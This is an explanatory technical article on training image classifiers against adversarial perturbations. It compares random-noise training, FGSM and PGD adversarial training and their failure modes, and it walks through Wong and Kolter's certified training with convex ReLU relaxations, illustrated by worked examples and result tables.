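# Training image classifiers against worst-case perturbations: random noise, ordinary adversarial training and the proven bounds of Wong and Kolter

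## Adversarial images and what "worst case" means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and since about 2013 researchers have known that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network give the wrong answer. A common response is to train the network on altered pictures. Some researchers add random noise, while others run an attack that searches for damaging changes and train on the results. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University instead trained networks to lower a proven upper limit on the harm that any small change could do. The protection measured for each kind of training depends on which changes count as small and on whether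 one measures it by attack or by proof.

### Scores, margins and loss

The network f takes an image as a list of numbers x, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. It passes this list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds a constant to each result. The layers are separated by simple non-linear units, most often ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output max(0, z) for an input z, so negative inputs become zero and positive ones are unchanged. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

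Take a picture of a 3. Its margin against a rival class, say 8, is the score for 3 minus the score for 8. The classifier is right when every margin is positive, and a single negative margin means a mistake. Training needs something smoother than right or wrong, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write directly in terms of the margins m₁, m₂ and so on:

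```
L = log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)
```

With one rival class, a margin of 5 gives a loss of about 0.007, a margin of 0 gives log 2, or about 0.69, and a margin of −5 gives about 5. If the loss is below log 2, every margin is positive and the answer is correct. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average of L over the training pictures.

This research often uses three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive each one as about 150,000 numbers. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each set aside 10,000 images for testing, so one image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on the full test set.

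### Which changes count

Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, show a photograph that a network classifies as a pig with 91% confidence. Adding 0.005 times a pattern that looks like television static makes the network classify the photograph as an airliner with 99% confidence. The pattern, which the slide labels "noise (NOT random)", has to be computed from the network.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers express this limit as a perturbation set, which contains all the changes δ that an attacker may add to a picture, and they usually define the set by a maximum size ε. In the ℓ∞ ball, each pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. In the ℓ2 ball, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel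 changes. In both cases, the altered values normally have to stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a picture.

The same value of ε allows changes of quite different sizes under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 produces a change of Euclidean (ℓ2) length 2.8. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 2.8 could make that change, or could turn just seven pixels from black to white, which an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 forbids.

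The allowed perturbation size also differs between datasets. A standard digital image has brightness steps of 1/255, and papers on CIFAR-10 usually allow a change of 2/255 or 8/255. On MNIST they allow 0.1, which is more than 25 brightness steps, and sometimes as much as 0.4. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified larger changes on MNIST because each pixel is close to either "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits after a change of 0.25 per pixel. We can therefore infer very little about accuracy at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 from accuracy at ε = 0.1 on MNIST.

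Both balls stand in for the set of all changes that leave a picture looking the same to a person, which nobody has managed to define. Wong and Kolter acknowledged that small rotations, for instance, can fool a classifier and mostly fall outside these balls.

### The robust training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard statement of what robust training should achieve, and traced its form back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. For N training pictures xᵢ with true classes yᵢ and a perturbation set S, it reads:

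```
choose θ to minimise   (1/N) · Σᵢ  max over δ in S of  L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)
```

The inner part finds the highest loss anywhere in one picture's perturbation set, called the worst-case loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the order matters because the maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the weights.

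If a network's worst-case loss on a picture is below 0.69, the network is guaranteed to classify every allowed version of that picture correctly, whatever method an attacker uses. But the worst-case loss is hard to compute, because it is the maximum over all the allowed versions.

For a linear classifier, whose margin is a weighted sum of the pixels, a single calculation gives the exact worst case. The most damaging change under an ℓ∞ limit of ε moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so the margin drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this calculation for logistic regression.

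This shortcut does not work for a network with ReLUs. If we know which units are on (positive input) and which are off, the network is again a linear function of the picture, but different changes to the picture switch different units. Each unit that the attacker can push either way doubles the number of on–off patterns to consider, so a hundred such units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. An attacker who follows the gradient uphill from some starting point may stop at a local peak and cannot tell whether a higher one exists elsewhere in the set of allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues restarted such a search 100,000 times on individual pictures and found many separate peaks of nearly equal height. This suggests that attacks can get close to the worst case, though they conceded that it does not rule out an isolated higher peak.

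There is probably no fast method for finding the exact worst case in every ReLU network. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) starts with a logical formula of m clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions holds, and converts it into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's highest output over all inputs between 0 and 1 is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any true-or-false assignment leaves unsatisfied. A method that always found this maximum could therefore decide whether the formula has a solution, which is a textbook hard problem. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) classifies checking ReLU networks over a box of inputs as co-NP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

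Soltanalian proves that this difficulty remains even when small random noise is added to every weight, so it does not depend on the weights having exact values. The proof relies on the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems efficiently. The theorem is about the worst networks that someone could build, and leaves open how hard the problem is for typical trained networks.

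Exact methods do work on small trained networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) needed about 3.5 seconds per test picture to determine exactly whether an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs was robust. Wong and Kolter's training had already made that network easy to check. The method is fast enough to run once after training but too slow to use during training, because a hundred passes over MNIST's 60,000 training pictures would require six million of these checks, or about eight months at that speed.

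### What each method puts in place of the maximum

Since nobody can afford the exact maximum during training, every practical method minimises something else.

Noise training draws δ at random from some distribution, such as the uniform distribution over the ℓ∞ ball, and minimises the average loss over the draws. The average loss can never exceed the worst-case loss, but it can be far lower. Suppose a picture has a loss of 0.01 on 99.9% of its perturbation set and a loss of 5 on the remaining 0.1%. The average loss is about 0.015, while the worst-case loss is 5. Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, start from the observation that classifiers vulnerable to adversarial changes are relatively robust to random noise.

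Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), treat the average and maximum loss as two ends of one scale. They raise the loss to a power q, average over random changes and take the q-th root. At q = 1 this is the plain average. As q grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit the result is the maximum. In the invented case above, q = 10 already gives about 2.5.

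Adversarial training runs an attack on each image and minimises the loss at the perturbation δ that the attack returns. The attack may be FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, or PGD, which takes many smaller steps. Either way, δ is in the perturbation set, so the loss at δ is at most the worst-case loss, and equals it if the attack finds the maximum.

Certified training, the family to which Wong and Kolter's method belongs, computes a number that the worst-case loss provably cannot exceed, and minimises that. To get such a number it replaces the set of scores the network can reach with a larger set that is easier to handle, a step called relaxation. The number may be exact but is usually too high. Melis and colleagues put the two bounds in one line:

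```
loss at the attack's δ   ≤   worst-case loss   ≤   computed bound
```

An attack can underestimate the worst-case loss, so a low loss under attack may mean that the network is robust or only that the attack is weak. Training against a weak attack can lower that loss without making the network robust. A computed bound can overestimate the worst-case loss, because it also covers combinations of scores that no permitted picture produces. A low bound still proves robustness, but a high one is ambiguous, and training against the bound penalizes the network for those impossible combinations too.

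### Two phrases with double meanings

Much of the literature uses "worst-case" for the attack side of that inequality. Goodfellow and colleagues define adversarial examples in terms of "intentionally worst-case perturbations" and say that training on FGSM images can be seen as minimising the worst-case error, although one gradient step does not guarantee this for a deep network. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes adversarial training as training against worst-case perturbations. In these passages the phrase means the worst change that somebody found or hoped to find, whereas Wong and Kolter mean the worst change that could exist, and they bound its effect without finding it. The point that determines their training loss lies in the enlarged set and need not correspond to any image. Reserving "worst-case loss" for the true maximum is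 clearest and fits the objective above.

"Random or ordinary adversarial images" is equally ambiguous. It can mean images with random noise added, most of which are not adversarial in the defined sense because the classifier still gets them right. It can also mean images from an ordinary attack such as PGD, which could be called random because it often starts from a random point in the perturbation set before it increases the loss. Comparing Wong and Kolter's method with training on such images therefore involves two comparisons, one with noise training and one with adversarial training, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

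### Three accuracies

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change, and it usually has to be bounded from above and below.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after a named attack. Every error the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so this figure is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate, a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the prediction. Some pictures without a certificate may still be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower limit. Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one counterexample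 refutes a certificate, whereas an empirical accuracy of, say, 90% already allows for individual failures.

Papers often report errors instead, and the conversion is simply 100% minus the error. The limits swap places in the process: an upper limit on error is a lower limit on accuracy. Names vary as well. Wong and Kolter's "robust error" is the share of test pictures without a certificate, while "adversarial error" in the work of Tjeng and colleagues is the true figure. Wong and Kolter's small convolutional network for MNIST, under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.1, shows all of these together, with the exact row from Tjeng and colleagues:

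| Measurement | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.80% | 98.20% |
| After a PGD attack | 4.11% | 95.89% |
| Exact | 4.38% | 95.62% |
| Certified by Wong and Kolter's bound | 5.82% | 94.18% |

PGD found adversarial examples for 411 of the 10,000 test pictures. The bound failed to certify 582, including those 411, which left 171 undecided. The exact method is a complete verifier, which means that, given enough time, it finds either an adversarial example or a proof of robustness for every picture. It found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for 27 of the 171 and proved the other 144 robust. Most larger networks have no such exact result, and the gap between attack and certificate can be much wider.

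Some papers report an attack success rate, which needs a different conversion because it is usually measured only on the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network has 80% standard accuracy and a 40% attack success rate measured this way, its empirical robust accuracy is 48% (0.8 × 0.6), not 60%.

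## How training on random noise and on attacked images works

Noise training and adversarial training use the same network and loss as ordinary training and change only the pictures. In ordinary training, the computer takes a small batch of training pictures, calculates how the average loss on the batch changes with each weight (the gradient with respect to θ, written ∇θ), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that loss. The learning rate η scales the adjustment. An epoch is one pass through all the training pictures, and the CIFAR-10 experiments below run for between 10 and about 200 epochs.

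### Noise training

Noise training adds one line to this loop:

```
for each batch of pictures x with classes y:
    draw δ at random
    θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(f(x + δ), y)
```

The noise is usually drawn either uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball or from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Gaussian noise has no limit on how much a single pixel can change, but its Euclidean length hardly varies. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the length is always close to 55σ. The training loop draws new noise each time an image comes up, so over 100 epochs the network trains on 100 noisy versions of it. This adds almost no computation, because drawing random numbers requires no extra pass through the network.

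Goodfellow and colleagues explained why training on random noise is an inefficient defence. The noise has a mean of zero and is independent from pixel to pixel, so its expected effect on any weighted sum of the pixels is zero. Close to a given picture, a network behaves much like a weighted sum, so most noise samples barely change the loss and many lower it. The researchers described adversarial training as a search through the same noisy pictures for the few hard ones. Their noise-trained networks remained about as easy to fool with FGSM as an ordinary network.

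### From one gradient step to many

FGSM replaces the random draw with a calculation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, a list with one number per pixel that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. For small changes the loss is nearly linear:

```
L(x + δ)  ≈  L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …
```

As with a linear classifier, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that helps the attacker:

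```
δ = ε · sign(g)        predicted rise in loss = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)
```

Take three pixels with gradients 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and ε = 0.1. FGSM changes them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, for a predicted rise of 0.071. The third pixel moves as far as the first although it contributes only 0.001, and over thousands of pixels such small contributions add up. (Under an ℓ2 limit the same reasoning gives a step of length ε along g itself.)

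Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to minimize the average of its loss on the original picture and its loss on the FGSM version. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this cut the network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured this with the same one-step attack they had used in training, which later proved to be a poor test.

The linear approximation gets worse with distance from the picture. PGD therefore takes shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. PGD training puts this attack inside the training loop:

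```
for each batch of pictures x with classes y:
    δ ← random point in the ball
    repeat K times:
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇δ L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)
    θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(f(x + δ), y)
```

Clipping cuts any pixel change beyond the limit back to −ε or ε. For other perturbation sets, the attack instead moves δ to the nearest allowed point, which is the projection in "projected gradient descent". "Descent" is a misnomer because the attack tries to increase the loss, as Cevher (2023) points out in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*.

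Each step of the attack needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so K steps multiply the number of gradient computations by K + 1. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a network attacked from the same point every time can learn a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the training images and steep right beside them. Starting the attack from a random point guards against this and adds little computation.

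### Why the weight update can treat δ as fixed

The last line of the PGD loop treats δ as a fixed list of numbers, even though a network with different weights would have a different worst δ. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation theory from the 1960s, says when this is legitimate. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one picture, and suppose that exactly one change δ* attains it. Then:

```
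∇φ(θ)  =  ∇θ L(f(x + δ*), y)
```

A small change in the weights moves the location of the maximum, but this movement adds nothing to the gradient because the loss is either flat at its peak or kept from rising further by the edge of the ball.

Real training meets the theorem's conditions only roughly. A ReLU has no gradient at zero, but Mądry and colleagues disregard this because training almost never lands exactly there. A larger problem is that PGD may stop at a local peak. They therefore apply the theorem to the smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that region, but it may do nothing about a higher peak elsewhere.

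Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) concede in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack falls short of the maximum, and they justify the method by its results. The tutorial adds, as a rule of thumb, that training seems to follow the theorem more closely when the attack is better at maximising the loss. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves, under several assumptions, that training converges if each attack comes close enough to a maximum, as measured by a criterion that the trainer can check.

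Even with a perfect attack, a training step can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that when several changes δ are tied for the maximum loss, a step against the gradient at one of them may not lower the worst-case loss. This contradicts a corollary by Mądry and colleagues, which said that such a step works at any maximising δ. Cevher, one of the paper's authors, teaches the problem with a single weight θ, a change δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θ·δ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0. There, every δ gives a loss of 0, so an attack could return δ = 1. The gradient for that δ is 1, so the update pushes θ below zero, which raises |θ| at any learning rate. Mądry and colleagues had proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, and assumed that it falls in the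 opposite direction.

Latorre and colleagues designed an update that combines several image perturbations that maximise the loss. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training, but PGD training of standard ReLU networks performed better. They say current theory cannot explain this. The justification for the training loop is therefore partly theoretical and partly the observation that the loss on attacked images falls during training.

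### The first results with many-step training

Mądry and colleagues made PGD training the standard method by showing that it works when the attack takes many steps and the network is large enough. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they trained against a 40-step attack with step size 0.01. The network had a standard accuracy of 98.8% and an empirical robust accuracy of 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starts. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a standard accuracy of 99.2%, but one FGSM step reduced it to 6.4%.

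On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. For their larger network, a wide version of the common ResNet design, they compared three kinds of training:

| Training (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Standard accuracy | After FGSM | After 7-step PGD | After 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

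The network trained on FGSM images classified those images more accurately than unaltered ones, yet PGD fooled it on every test picture. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of images that a one-step attack produces, which a network can learn to recognise. PGD training did make the network more resistant, but it lowered standard accuracy by eight points, and attacks could still fool the network on more than half of the test pictures.

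Network size also affected the results. A narrower network trained the same way reached 79.4% accuracy on unmodified images and 43.7% on images attacked with 20-step PGD. The smallest MNIST networks were accurate after ordinary training but predicted the same class for every image when trained on PGD images.

MNIST was an unusually easy case. In the robust MNIST network, the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Combined with the ReLU that follows, such a filter sets every pixel below some brightness to zero, which erases small changes to dark pixels. Photographs have pixels of every brightness, so this thresholding doesn't protect them in the same way. Even on MNIST, thresholding was not enough by itself. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into networks by hand, PGD fooled those networks on every test picture.

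These numbers are now history, and the best adversarially trained networks of today do far better on CIFAR-10 under stronger attacks.

### TRADES

The best-known variant is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It separates getting the unaltered picture right from giving the same answer all around it:

```
choose θ to minimise the average of
    L(f(x), y)  +  β · max over δ in S of  KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )
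```

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network computes from its scores. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A PGD-style attack looks for the change to the image that moves the probabilities furthest, instead of the change with the highest loss. The true class y appears only in the first term, so the second term rewards consistent predictions, whether or not they are correct. The weight of the second term is β, and a larger β usually gives more robustness and less standard accuracy.

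### Fast training and catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe takes about 83 hours on a single graphics card of 2019. Wong and Kolter also worked on making attack-based training cheaper. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to the one-step attack that Mądry and colleagues had found useless and made two changes. They started from a uniformly random point in the ball, and they took a step of 1.25ε before clipping. All the networks below are of one type (an 18-layer ResNet), and the attack is PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts:

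| Training (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Standard accuracy | After PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the unaltered picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

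They describe the one-step method in their abstract as "as effective as" PGD training. In their table, PGD training is 4.6 points more robust but takes between five and six times as long. The claim is more accurate when the one-step method is compared with the roughly 45% that Mądry and colleagues had reached with a different network. The one-step method took about 6 minutes to reach 45%, and PGD training took about 17. Much of the reduction from the original 83 hours came from general techniques for fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which also speed up PGD training.

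As a stricter check, Wong and colleagues ran an exact verifier on small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, it proved robustness on 96.8% of test images after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

A random start matters so much because, without one, FGSM moves practically every pixel by exactly ε, and the network never trains on smaller changes. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, about 62% of the pixels end up at the limit and the rest between 0.25ε and ε. A step of 2ε pushes every pixel to the limit again, and training fails again. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training images have to cover the whole perturbation set.

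They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. At some point in one-step training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero, even on the training images. The network still resists the one-step attack, so the failure doesn't show up in the training loss.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a second run with more frequent measurements, the drop took 75 batches. Between two sets of saved weights 100 batches apart, standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while the FGSM and PGD directions went from closely aligned (a cosine of 0.82) to unrelated (0.00). After that, the FGSM step no longer raised the loss, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images. Weak attacks did not reveal the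 collapse, and accuracy under three-step PGD appeared to climb to 86%.

A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues used the settings that Wong and colleagues recommended and still saw the collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They argued that clipping contributes to it, because clipping can cancel much of the FGSM step and leave something close to random noise. Their method, N-FGSM, combines noise training with adversarial training. It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε per pixel, takes a full step of ε from there, and does not clip. A pixel can then move by as much as 3ε, well outside the perturbation set, so the training loss is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst-case loss. N-FGSM avoided the collapse over a wide range of ε.

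Other remedies are meant to keep the loss close to linear inside the ball, since FGSM is accurate only where the linear approximation holds. GradAlign, by Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, adds a penalty when the gradients at a picture and at a nearby random point differ in direction. The penalty involves the gradient of a gradient, so training takes about three times as much computation as with plain FGSM. A later method, ELLE, also penalises departures from linearity. Some researchers add a certified-training bound to the loss for the same purpose.

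Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty such methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, trained it three times for 100 epochs with each method, and kept the weights that did best against PGD on 1,000 held-out pictures:

| Training (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Standard accuracy | After AutoAttack (mean ± s.d.) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
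| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 min |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 min |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign in a third of the time. ELLE's result depended heavily on the random seed, as its very large spread shows. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD row is used for comparison. They applied weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average over recent training, to all the one-step methods. The best of these scored 50.1%, and PGD training with weight averaging scored 0.4 points higher.

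Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Pan attributes it to the weights. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to reverse the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that a network learns to respond to instead of the picture's content. That would fit the older finding that networks trained on FGSM images classify them better than unaltered pictures. Both accounts could be true, since the backdoor comparison concerns what the network learns and Pan's concerns why training does not correct it.

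Pan's explanation led to a simple repair: resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Pan added this to a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, matching PGD training with weight averaging in about half the time. With so few runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The repair fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights lose their robustness too.

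### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a slower problem. In ordinary training, accuracy on test pictures usually keeps improving, or at least holds steady, for as long as one trains. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy behaves differently. It peaks shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then declines on test pictures while it keeps rising on training pictures. They measured the decline with PGD under ℓ∞ limits:

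| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this happens with many-step attacks, develops over many epochs and does not lower accuracy on attacked training images. Larger networks reached a higher peak accuracy on attacked test images, but their accuracy also declined afterwards.

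The most effective remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, tracked robust accuracy on them, and kept the weights from the best epoch. An 18-layer network chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that did best on the test set itself. Penalties on large weights and stronger random alterations of the training pictures all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Adding half a million pictures without human labels was the only change that clearly improved on early stopping, raising peak robust accuracy to 59.8%. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a similar stopping rule in 2014, based on the error rate on attacked validation pictures.

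Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, which seemed a large advance on PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure came from weights saved before the end of training. In their own run, TRADES peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped early and tested with the same network design and 20-step attack as in the TRADES paper, reached 57.7%. Comparing one method's peak with another's final result can therefore give a gap that is off by eight points on CIFAR-10, which is more than most new methods claim to gain.

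Researchers are still studying the cause of the decline. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) trained on CIFAR-10 with four values of ε and found that it was severe at 8/255 but mild at 2/255. The paper looks for the cause in the features the network uses to recognise each class. A more mathematical account by Xiao and colleagues appears in *PRBench* (2025). When the weights change slightly, the worst δ can jump to a different part of the ball, and the gradient jumps with it. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss contains an extra term proportional to the size of these jumps. In a smaller ball the competing maxima are closer together, so the jumps should be smaller, which would be consistent with the mild decline at 2/255.

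*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test pictures that a network classified robustly at its peak but no longer did by the end of training. The network still classified the unaltered versions correctly, but it tolerated less change to them, probably because it had memorised accidental details of the training pictures that an attacker can exploit. Such memorising is not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer, a different network design, can fit its attacked training pictures almost perfectly and still have a small robust test error, provided the perturbations are small enough relative to the signal in the data.

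In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) suspect that the problem lies in the loss that the attack raises. Cevher's lecture gives an example with a picture of a dog and four possible classes. One perturbation gives the dog a probability of 0.49 and the cat 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.71. Another gives the dog 0.26 and the other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the classifier is still right, but the loss is 1.35. An attack that raises the loss therefore selects the second perturbation and misses a real adversarial example. Robey and colleagues instead attack the margin between the correct class and each wrong class in turn, keep the most damaging perturbation, and train on the cross-entropy loss for the image it produces.

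In the CIFAR-10 results that Cevher shows, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from a peak of 46.7% to 39.9% by the end of ordinary PGD training with ten-step attacks. With the new method, also using ten steps, it went from 45.7% to 45.4%. The new method nearly eliminated the decline but did not raise the peak. It also needs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes, whereas early stopping requires almost no extra computation.

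## How Wong and Kolter train against a proven worst case

For each training picture, Wong and Kolter compute a lower limit on every margin that holds for all allowed changes to the picture. They turn these limits into a loss and reduce it by gradient descent. This method does not search for damaging pictures, whereas the loss in adversarial training depends on which ones the attack finds.

A network small enough to check by hand can illustrate the steps. It has one input number x, two ReLUs and one rival class, and its margin is:

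```
m(x) = c − ReLU(x + 0.2) + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)
```

The unaltered "picture" is x = 0 and ε is 1, so an attacker may choose any x from −1 to 1. The constant c has no fixed value yet because changing it makes the case easier or harder without changing the arithmetic. As x increases from −1, the margin stays at c until x = −0.2, falls to c − 0.7 at x = 0.5, and rises to c − 0.2 at x = 1. The true worst case is therefore a margin of c − 0.7.

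Noise and FGSM both give more favourable results. The margin at x = 0 is c − 0.2, and its average under uniform noise is c − 0.235. FGSM follows the slope at x = 0 and moves the full distance to x = 1, skipping the dip and ending at c − 0.2 again. PGD with small steps would settle near x = 0.5 from most starting points, but 40% of its random starts lie below −0.2, where the gradient is zero and the attack never moves.

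### From reachable scores to a linear program

Wong and Kolter begin with the set of all score lists that the network can produce from allowed versions of a picture, which they call the adversarial polytope. The lowest margin in this set is the exact worst case. Despite its name, the set is usually not convex, so a straight line between two of its points can pass outside it. This makes the set hard to search, so they enclose it in a larger convex set. If the true class scores higher than every other class throughout the larger set, it also does so throughout the original.

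They build the larger set by relaxing one ReLU at a time. Write ẑ for the input of a ReLU and z for its output, and let l and u be limits that ẑ cannot cross for any allowed picture. If u is negative, the unit is always off and z = 0. If l is positive, the unit is always on and z = ẑ. Neither case needs any approximation. A unit with l below zero and u above it is unstable, and for such units they replace z = max(0, ẑ) with three inequalities:

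```
z ≥ 0          z ≥ ẑ          z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)
```

The third inequality keeps the output on or below the straight line between the neuron's two limits, from an output of 0 at ẑ = l to an output of u at ẑ = u. The three inequalities form a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and the relaxed unit may output any value inside it. The error can be largest at ẑ = 0, where the real output is 0 but the triangle allows up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1. Rüdiger Ehlers had used the same triangle in 2017 as one step in an exact verifier.

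With the triangles in place, the layers, the pixel limits, the three inequalities and the margin are all linear. Finding the smallest margin is then a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Each rival class has its own program, and if the smallest margin is positive for all of them, the picture has a certificate.

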